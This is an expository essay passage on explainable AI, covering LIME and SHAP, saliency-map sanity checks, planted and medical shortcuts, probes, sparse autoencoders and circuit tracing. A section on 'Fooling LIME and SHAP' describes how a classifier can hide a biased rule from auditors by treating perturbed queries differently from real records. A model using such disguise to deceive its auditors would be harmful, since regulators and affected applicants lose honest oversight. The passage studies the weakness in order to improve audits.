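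The three rules for Lucie's penalty show the source of the conflict. Suppose the explanation names only her late payment. If the penalty requires both the late payment and the overdraft, removing the late payment removes the whole penalty, so the explanation gets the best possible score on comprehensiveness. It gets the worst possible score on sufficiency, because the late payment alone produces no penalty. If either one is enough for the penalty, the scores are reversed. "Because of your late payment" could therefore mean that the late payment was necessary for the penalty, as in the first case, or sufficient for it, as in the second.

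Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete specification. Someone has to decide what claim about the model an explanation expresses, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They think the setting can justify some of these decisions, and their test case is the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants. Lucie wants to know what to change, so the relevant comparison for her is removing one entry at a time. A clinician who wants to know whether a visible tumour was enough for a diagnosis would find a test of sufficiency more useful.

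A good result on such a measure doesn't show whether a feature is informative. In the savings example, removing the amount customers hold for others makes the model less accurate, so the large score would pass a test that looks for a loss of accuracy. Haufe and colleagues point out that these tests share this limitation with the methods they are supposed to check.

### Surrogates and truth

LIME's weighted sum is a different model from SmartCredit. The philosopher Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that surrogates therefore can't explain a model, because a scientific explanation must be true and a surrogate is always false of its target. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who says that "explanations must be wrong", for the same reason that Afroogh and colleagues gave against post hoc methods. Páez also considers the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's suggestion that a surrogate could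 serve as a template. For example, the bank might build a small decision tree that imitates SmartCredit and enter Lucie's details to get an explanation of her refusal. Páez objects that this drops the requirement that an explanation be true from the start.

Páez also rejects a complete list of the network's weights as an explanation. One objection, which Lucie shared, is that such a list is too tangled for anyone to see how the inputs relate to the output. Another is that nobody can verify which weights the hidden layers use, because many different settings fit the training data equally well. This second objection is mistaken, because SmartCredit has specific weights even if the data don't determine them, and the bank was able to show them to Lucie.

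Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), defends surrogates by comparing them to idealised models in science, which help people to understand even though they are false. The ideal gas law, for instance, falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it explains very well why heating a sealed tin raises the pressure inside. Páez's view is closer to Fleisher's than the title of Páez's paper suggests. Páez recommends dropping the word "explanation" in favour of "understandable AI", and allows that a surrogate may only need to be "true enough" for its users' purposes.

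The comparison is a good one, but it also shows when a surrogate will fail. An idealisation is harmless if what it leaves out makes little difference to the question. Physicists know roughly when this stops being true of the gas law, for example at very high pressures. A weighted sum leaves out how features work together, which is what Lucie needs to know if her penalty requires both a late payment and an overdraft. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a model may be too irregular for any weighted sum to fit it, even close to the input, and suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it to the user. A bank that did this would give its customers something like the physicist's knowledge of where the gas law fails. But the bank would still have to choose the copies, and a good average fit can hide a large error in the one change that Lucie is considering.

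Buijsman's account in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (2022) suggests a different answer from Páez's. Buijsman takes an explanation to be a generalisation that shows what would happen in other cases, and considers it better if it is more accurate, covers more cases or uses more abstract variables. The generalisation need not describe a cause. A credit score can depend mathematically on the entries in a file, as a total depends on the numbers in a column.

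If the bank adopted this reading, it could present the surrogate as a claim about SmartCredit's scores instead of a picture of how SmartCredit works. The claim would be that, for files that differ from Lucie's only in income and late payments, a certain weighted sum comes within 10 points of SmartCredit's score. This may be true even though the network computes nothing like a weighted sum, and an auditor can check it by running more files. But the claim concerns only the outputs. In the case where the fee for her late payment pushed Lucie's bonus out of range, an accurate generalisation could still cite the late payment, even though SmartCredit never counted it against her.

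## Tests of explanations where the right answer is known

An auditor cannot check an explanation of SmartCredit against the right answer, because nobody knows which features the network relies on. Researchers avoid this problem by building a model that relies on a feature they have chosen. They confirm the reliance without using any explanation, for example by adding the feature to some inputs and seeing whether the output changes. Then they test whether the explanation method identifies the feature. A stricter test also runs the method on a model that ignores the feature, since a method might highlight the feature whatever the model does.

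Explanations are easiest to test on models small enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained weighted sums and decision trees to tell favourable reviews of books and DVDs from unfavourable ones. They allowed each model at most ten words per review, so they knew which words it had used. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them. A rival method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. LIME's result is encouraging, but a model that uses at most ten words per review is much simpler than SmartCredit.

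### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also built a bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on them using features from Google's Inception image network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

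They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow a wolf, and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten students trusted it to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same photographs, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow.

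The researchers deliberately built the reliance on snow into the network, though later writers sometimes cite it as a flaw that LIME discovered in a working image network. LIME still succeeded, but the test was fairly easy: snow is easy to see and has a name, and nearly half the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

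The same researchers also tested a less artificial case, a classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism. It scored 94% on the original test posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who relied on the original test would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages. People with no background in machine learning who saw explanations of both classifiers were good at choosing the one that did better there.

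### Networks with random weights

A heat map can look sensible even if it depends very little on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. The heat map should change because the scrambled network can no longer recognise anything, so they could run the test without knowing the correct heat map.

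Plain gradient maps did change, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients at a late layer to make a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same picture of a bird whether or not the network could recognise one. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network.

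In another check, the researchers shuffled the labels before training. The networks memorised the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. A doctor could easily mistake such a map over a scan for evidence that the network had learned something about the disease.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible as the weights were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores within it soon bore no relation to the original. The outline persists partly because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel around a white digit scores zero, so the shape of the digit appears whatever the weights are.

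A good method can fail these checks. If an image contains only a digit, a good map for the trained network and a meaningless map for the random one may both show the digit. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because its maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those for a random network. I would treat a failure on the original checks as a reason for suspicion, but a pass as very weak evidence that a method works, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

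### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An engineer checking a finished model usually doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation by planting shortcuts in training images. They trained some networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag, "MGH", onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. For other networks, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They also used knee X-rays and dog photographs.

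To confirm that a network relied on the tag, the researchers pasted it onto untagged images that the network had placed in other age groups. They counted the network as relying on the tag if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the pre-puberty group. For the comparison networks, the figure had to stay below 10% for every planted signal and every group.

When an image contained the tag, the heat maps highlighted it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1, and the maps for hands averaged between 0.65 and 0.81. No method reliably identified the blur. The maps also marked the tag for networks that ignored it, so an engineer who saw it highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. For the dogs, plain gradient maps were closer to the ideal for the network that ignored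 the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71).

The engineer may also have only images without the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps then give no warning. The maps did change, though. For three of the four attribution methods, the maps for the two kinds of network had a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. But an engineer with one network has nothing to compare it with, and an odd-looking map of a hand doesn't suggest a missing tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task.

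Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who saw only its predictions, a classifier that relied on a planted signal got a median rating of 4. People who saw explanations but had no warning about such signals gave it a median of 3, the midpoint of the scale. One kind of explanation also lowered the median for a sound classifier to 3. When the researchers told participants what to look for, only those using TCAV rejected the flawed classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it can reveal a planted signal only if the user thinks to test for it.

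Attributions are therefore most useful for following up a suspicion about something visible. Adebayo and colleagues advise running them on inputs that contain the suspected shortcut, for the answer that the shortcut is thought to favour. Because attributions can raise false alarms, it also seems wise to paste the tag onto other images and see whether the model's answers change. This test is more convincing than the heat map, and an engineer who already suspects the tag can run it without making a heat map.

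Sometimes a model makes an error because something is missing from the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training photographs, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM couldn't reveal the problem, because its heat map can't mark a patch that isn't in the photograph. The researchers found it by tracing the answer back to the training images that had influenced it most, and to the regions within them. Lucie's bank would have less trouble with missing information, because an empty entry in a file can still receive a score.

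Other recent work looks for shortcuts that are not known in advance. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) provides 130 image models with 18 types of built-in reliance, including some that are hard to guess, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman is wearing the suit. Researchers can adjust the strength of each reliance to find out how weak a shortcut must be before a method misses it. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), SpRAy, a method that groups large numbers of heat maps to find unusual ones, often failed when the irrelevant feature usually appeared with the object. Altering features one at a time with an image generator worked better, and revealed that two models of similar accuracy relied on different irrelevant features.

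For text, *UNMASK* (2026) starts from cases where a shortcut would give the wrong answer. Suppose the classifier is suspected of using the word "Posting" as a sign of atheism. The program collects posts about Christianity that contain the word and checks whether the classifier labels them "atheism" significantly more often than posts without it. If so, the program then tests altered versions of the posts. It relies on the classifier's mistakes as evidence and uses no attribution scores.

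### Classifiers that hide a biased rule

In all these tests the builders wanted someone to find the shortcut, but a bank that discriminates would not. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that has to let regulators query its model, and built classifiers such a company might use. The classifiers decided purely by race or sex, but LIME and SHAP made them look harmless.

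The trick is possible because both methods run a model on altered copies of real people's records, and many of the copies look nothing like the real ones. A model can therefore treat the copies differently from real people. The researchers tried this on three datasets, covering criminal defendants, American communities and German loan applicants. In the simplest version, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every new case in two of the datasets and for 91% of cases in the third.

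The attack worked less well against SHAP. When the classifier used two irrelevant features as decoys, the attack removed race from first place in only 67% of cases in one dataset and 71% in another. SHAP's scores have to add up to a fixed total, and Slack and colleagues think this tends to spread them over several features. Disguising the classifiers from SHAP also made them follow the original biased rule less closely, and they agreed with it on only 75% to 91% of new cases.

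A regulator can detect a rule this crude by counting decisions. If a bank refuses every Black applicant and accepts everyone else, the pattern is visible in its records, whatever SHAP's scores are. A milder bias, mixed with legitimate considerations, would be much harder to see in the totals, and a regulator would most want a trustworthy explanation in such cases.

### Shortcuts in medical models

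Models can also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes work by Zech and colleagues, whose models predicted pneumonia partly by learning where an X-ray came from. This shortcut works well as long as some hospitals have more pneumonia patients than others.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods on systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays and found that they relied on confounding factors. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, these included left/right markers, written annotations and image borders. This is probably the best example of XAI's value in medicine, because the systems' failure at new hospitals was separate evidence that something was wrong. DeGrave and colleagues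 warn that even success on outside data wouldn't have proved that a system relied on signs of the disease.

Heat maps alone are less conclusive. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the maps for correct diagnoses highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. They also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, which the researchers describe only as possible shortcuts. That caution is justified because the networks in the planted tests often ignored a tag that their heat maps marked. A better test would be to edit the wires out of some images and run the network again.

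### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they did very well. The usual measure of performance is the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

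| What the model had to go on | AUC for race |
| --- | --- |
| X-rays from datasets not used in training | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-rays with the regions marked by saliency maps hidden | 0.67 or more |

Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature of the images that explained the networks' performance. Removing information about bone density made hardly any difference. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Performance fell when the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps had highlighted, so those regions mattered, but the networks still did better than chance.

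A saliency map was perhaps the wrong tool for this question, because it marks locations, and the information the networks used seems to be spread over the whole image. Even a perfect map of a relevant patch would not show whether the patch's brightness, texture or shape had mattered.

Later research has partly explained how models predict race from chest x-rays. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether race was embedded in the shades of grey instead of the anatomy. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, they found that a count of how many pixels had each shade was enough to predict race, even though such a count discards all the structure in the picture. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition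 of race in chest x-rays* (2024) points to how hospitals take the images, including the position of the patient. This casts doubt on Gichoya and colleagues' assumption that, for two of their datasets, the hospitals' imaging process was the same for patients of every race. Nobody has shown that these factors account for the whole effect.

A network that can learn to predict race won't necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, reports an MIT finding that models seem to use race, sex and age as diagnostic shortcuts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, found little sign of this for race. Using 230,697 X-rays, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of six existing image networks, including one trained on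 chest X-rays and one on biomedical images. The classifiers could predict whether a patient was Black or white with an average AUC of 0.83. But when the researchers removed from the activations whatever a linear formula could use to predict race, the AUC for detecting ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, fell by only 0.0015. Removing the same kind of information about heart failure, which was harder to predict than race, lowered it by 0.018.

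The models still performed unequally across racial groups. For a typical model, the gap in AUC was 0.069, far too large for a drop of 0.0015 to explain, and it was associated with differences in how common the findings were in each group. Kim and colleagues note that they measured only linear use, and a more flexible classifier could still recover race from the altered activations with an AUC of 0.91. Race may therefore have some influence that their test missed. But the case shows why the presence of information about a feature in a model's activations is poor evidence that the model's output depends on that feature.

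If the signal is partly in the background, cropping the image might make race harder to predict. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs before training a diagnostic network. On images from another hospital system, the AUC for predicting race from the network's activations fell from 0.623 to 0.593, and diagnostic performance barely declined. On images from the original dataset, cropping did not change the prediction of race. This modest gain fits the view that the signal is nearly everywhere in the image.

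### When no one has planted an answer

Most models have no known shortcut to look for, so researchers test explanations by removing parts of the input instead. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show that the results depend heavily on how those parts are removed. They compared seven kinds of saliency map for a network that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They deleted the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, giving a low score.

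When the researchers painted the patches black, deleting them in random order scored 0.355, and the maps that were specific to a diagnosis scored between 0.346 and 0.358. By this test, the maps were almost no better than random order. When they instead made the network skip the patches, random deletion scored 0.512 and the two best maps scored 0.336. The likely reason is that black squares are so unlike anything in a real scan that they disrupt the network wherever they are.

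Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods also changed. The change at the top is weak evidence, because the two best methods swapped places by margins well within the statistical uncertainty. The network was also right only 57% of the time, though an explanation can be faithful to a bad network. The result about black squares seems more important to me, because someone who had tried only black squares would have concluded that all the maps were useless.

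The training method also affects how faithful explanations are. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained some image networks in the standard way and others to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. Grad-CAM's maps were generally more faithful for the second group. This suggests that people who want good explanations should consider them when choosing how to train a model.

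### Models that are readable by construction

Cynthia Rudin recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. In Slack and colleagues' summary, she argues that a post hoc explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model, and that it presents correlations instead of information about the original computation. The tests with planted tags and disguised classifiers are good evidence that such explanations can be unfaithful. If a bank scored its customers with a short list of rules, a regulator could read the list to see whether it included race.

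In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) challenge the usual objection that readable models are too weak for difficult tasks, especially language. Their team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the work on random weights and planted tags. They present Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as sports or Mediterranean cuisine, and used a trained program to label over a trillion tokens, or pieces of words, with them. They then trained the model to pass its results through variables tied to these concepts just before it chooses a word.

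Each possible word gets a raw score, and that score is a plain sum:

score of a word = sum of the contributions of all the concepts + a remainder

Suppose the model is filling a gap in a sentence, and "referee" has a score of 3.0, of which 2.0 comes from "sports", 0.4 from "law" and 0.6 from the remainder. Removing the contribution of "sports" leaves a score of exactly 1.0, with no need for a surrogate or an estimate. The model also learned by filling in hidden words, so a text with a hidden word is an ordinary input for it. Measuring a word's importance by hiding it therefore avoids the artificial inputs that made LIME and SHAP easy to fool.

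Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts slightly reduced the model's performance, and that this reduction did not grow as they increased the computing power used in training a thousandfold. The model's average score on standard tests is within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Interpretability, by their measures, improved with scale. These results are strong evidence against the trade-off that DARPA expected, at least for models of this size.

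However, Steerling-8B is readable in a much narrower sense than a list of rules. The sum shows that "sports" added 2.0 to "referee", but not how the many layers before it produced "sports". Those layers are as hard to read as those in any other language model. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

A variable's label also doesn't establish what the variable represents. Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which requires that the numbers correctly predict the effect of changing a variable, from semantic faithfulness, which requires that the human description of the variable be right. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The numbers would still correctly predict the effect of changing it, but anyone who read the label would misunderstand what had influenced the output.

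This could happen because training rewards such a variable for matching the labels but also rewards the model for predicting words, and information about gender helps to choose between "he" and "she" in a match report. On a teleosemantic theory, there is more reason to say that this variable is about sport than to say so of any unlabelled neuron, because training selected it partly for matching the labels. But training also selected it partly for predicting words, and the program that produced the labels makes mistakes. On an informational theory, the variable may be about sport and gender together.

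Suppose the bank rebuilt SmartCredit in this way, with a variable labelled "late payment" that subtracted 60 points from Lucie's score. The size of the subtraction would be certain, but if the variable also carried information about her sex, some of the 60 points might have nothing to do with her paying late. The bank could check for this by changing only the sex in otherwise identical files and seeing whether the variable's value changes.

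## Finding what internal states represent by changing them

Nobody has labelled the units in SmartCredit's middle layers, so a researcher who suspects that one of them represents late payment has to start from its activations. The easiest thing to try is predicting late payment from those activations.

### Probes

Suppose the researcher has 10,000 old files and knows which customers paid late. She runs every file through SmartCredit and records the 128 activations of one layer. She uses 8,000 of the files to train a probe, a weighted sum of those activations that separates late payers from everyone else, and tests it on the remaining 2,000. If the probe does much better than guessing on the new files, the layer carries information about late payment.

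Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, explain why a probe should be simple. A complicated one could compute late payment from almost any scrambled version of the file, so its success would be better evidence about the data than about the network. They add that an equally simple probe must fail on the raw input. SmartCredit can't meet this condition for late payment, because the file has an entry for it. A better target would be something the file doesn't record, such as whether a customer is about to lose her job.

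The same problem comes up with language. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough facts about geography and gender that a weighted sum can extract. A probe that finds the locations of cities in a language model may be finding information that was already in those counts. A more impressive case, and Li and colleagues' main illustration, is a network trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons matched the best purpose-built systems at predicting whether a review was favourable.

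A probe can show only that a network's internal states contain certain information. The network may make little use of it, as Kim and colleagues found with race in chest X-rays.

### Concept vectors

TCAV, the method that helped people reject a flawed dog classifier once they knew what to look for, goes a step further. It starts with a probe and then measures whether the output is sensitive to what the probe found:

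1. The user picks a concept and collects examples that have it, such as files with a late payment, along with a random set of other files.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer.
3. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the late payers, is the concept vector, v.
4. For each customer of interest, the program calculates how fast the output changes as the activations a move very slightly along v. This sensitivity is the gradient of the output at a, multiplied by v.
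5. The program reports the share of customers for whom the sensitivity has a given sign, and repeats the whole procedure with random sets in place of the concept, to see what share a meaningless direction would get.

Suppose a layer has two units and v is (0.8, 0.6). Lucie's score falls at a rate of 50 points per unit of activation in the first unit and rises at a rate of 10 in the second. Her sensitivity to the concept is −50 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 = −34. If 90 of 100 low-scoring customers have a negative sensitivity, compared with about 50 for random directions, then moving towards "late payment" in this layer tends to lower their scores.

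The result is evidence that the output depends on a direction, but the user chose the direction's name and may have chosen wrongly. If late payers usually have overdrafts, the classifier may have found a direction that represents overdrafts rather than late payment. The classifier may also rely heavily on a unit that only cancels noise in another unit, like the flatmates' money in the savings example. The output's sensitivity to the direction may then come entirely from that unit.

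### Splitting activations into features

Probes and concept vectors find only the concepts researchers choose to look for, but sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance. They are based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. These directions overlap, which would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The overlap would cause little interference because only a few features are active at once.

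As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the autoencoder tries to rebuild each list of activations x from a few directions d out of a very large stock:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

An encoder calculates the amounts z from x, turning negative amounts into zero, and a decoder adds up the directions. Training adjusts both to minimise

average of ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

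The first term penalises inaccurate copies of the activations, the second penalises the use of many directions, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations (−1.2, 1.6) as twice the third direction, using neither of the others. For Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 directions, 32 for each unit in the layer.

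The directions are unlabeled, so a person or another language model reads the passages in which a direction is most active and writes down what they have in common. A common check is to give this label to a language model and measure how well the model predicts where the direction will be active in other text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training doesn't reward directions for being readable, and that a label can pass the check by describing something correlated with what the direction does. If a direction in SmartCredit responded to overdrafts, for example, the label "late payment" would pass because the two tend to occur together.

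Williams and colleagues observe that researchers use the word "feature" both for the vehicle, such as a direction, and for the content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. This double meaning makes it easy to miss that a researcher who reports a "late-payment feature" may have found a direction and only assumed that it represents late payment.

Increasing the number of directions also changes what they seem to be about, because one feature often splits into several narrower ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model made by Anthropic. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Williams and colleagues reply that splitting is a problem only if you assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists, for example,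 study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the real level.

That answer is good enough for a scientist who wants to predict or control a network, but it is less satisfactory for Lucie. A small autoencoder might yield "late payment" where a large one yields "late payment by a customer under 25", and the bank could defend only the first as a reason.

### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show that a label that fits a neuron on one dataset can fail badly on others. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs, so anyone who had seen only those questions would have called it a song neuron. Among sentences from Wikipedia,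 it responded most to ones that began with a date and described an event. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators then examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also both saw one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions in activation space, which nobody would expect to mean anything. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

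The explanation is partly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest in any direction within a region are therefore often close together, and so similar, whether or not the direction means anything. Some directions did seem to have a more general meaning. For instance, the word "quick" became steadily rarer along neuron 275.

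*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its method may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that promote one particular next word and draws its examples from The Pile, a large mixture of different kinds of text. The first reason seems stronger because studying such neurons ties each label to the neuron's effect on the output, not just to the examples that activated it. The mixture helps, but the paper concedes that a neuron might still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text.

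### Readable features in untrained networks

The test that replaced an image network's weights with random numbers has a counterpart for language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomized models, using 100 million tokens of text. For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 features, then used the labels to predict which words in a text had activated them.

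In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model fresh noise every time a word appeared. The scores fell to roughly chance, so the method does not produce good labels for just any input.

A random network can yield readable features because it still processes a word the same way each time, so "active on the word *bank*" can be an accurate label for a direction in a network that has learned nothing. Most features of the random networks responded to one word or a handful. In the trained networks, features became less tied to particular words in the later layers, but the usual scores didn't reflect this difference.

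Bricken and colleagues, however, had found that such scores clearly separated trained from random networks with a single layer, and Karvonen and colleagues had found much more structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that the gap was also wider in their own smallest models, and that chess positions lack the sparse structure that language has before a network processes it. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found anything extra in trained models.

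Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and instead restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, the autoencoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, they started out random and could move only a limited distance. In a third, the encoder was random.

| Measure | Fully trained | Handicapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the variation in activations rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
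| Score of the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading concepts from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most here because it involves intervening on the model, and the handicapped autoencoders did just as well on it. But one of the handicaps is less strict than it sounds. The directions that could move had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with one that training picks out. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still change the directions a good deal.

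Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, so they could check whether autoencoders found the right ones. When all the directions were equally common, one autoencoder design found 99.9% of them. The other three rebuilt about two-thirds of the variation in the activations, yet one of these found only three directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is realistic, the best design found 43% and the rest found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Reproducing the activations well is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions they were made from.

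### From Austin to Sacramento

Probes and labels both rely on correlations between inputs and activations, and anything correlated with late payment can produce the same pattern. An intervention changes the state and keeps the input fixed. If the output then changes, a correlated entry in the file can't be responsible, because the file hasn't changed. The intervention also tests the label, which predicts a particular change that may not happen.

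The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or used a direct link between Dallas and Austin learned from its training text.

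To find out, they used the method from *Circuit Tracing*. Ameisen and colleagues first train a "cross-layer transcoder", a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It imitates the output of the model's layers of neurons with sparse features, 30 million of them in this case. They substitute it for the neurons and run the prompt, adding a correction wherever the imitation is off. They also hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. The effect of one active feature on a later one is then simple to calculate:

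contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

If a feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to "say Austin". An "attribution graph" shows the features and their contributions. The researchers remove the weak parts of the graph, label the features by reading passages that activate them, and group features with related labels.

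The graph for Dallas had both routes. A group of features labelled "Texas" received input from "Dallas" and contributed to "say Austin". A group labelled "say a capital" also contributed to "say Austin". The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to the answer.

So far this was only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model, and they fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude continued with something that wasn't a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features corresponded to California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Claude answered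 "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that the representation plays a causal role. A random disturbance might easily have stopped Claude from saying "Austin", but it would seldom have produced the capital of the state that the researchers had put in. A direct link between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain the new answer either, since Dallas was still in the prompt.

The swap is weaker evidence that the features are about California. They came from a run in which Claude was about to say "Sacramento", so they might represent something closer to "the place governed from Sacramento", or just make Claude more likely to say "Sacramento". The researchers had separate features labelled "say Sacramento", but that separation depends on the labels. They could test this by making the same swap while asking for the largest city in the state. If the answer changed from Houston to Los Angeles, the features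 would have to represent more than the name of a capital.

Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in features for places that aren't American states, and some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention. They suggest that such features fit the mechanism less naturally. The mechanism may therefore be for American states more than for places in general.

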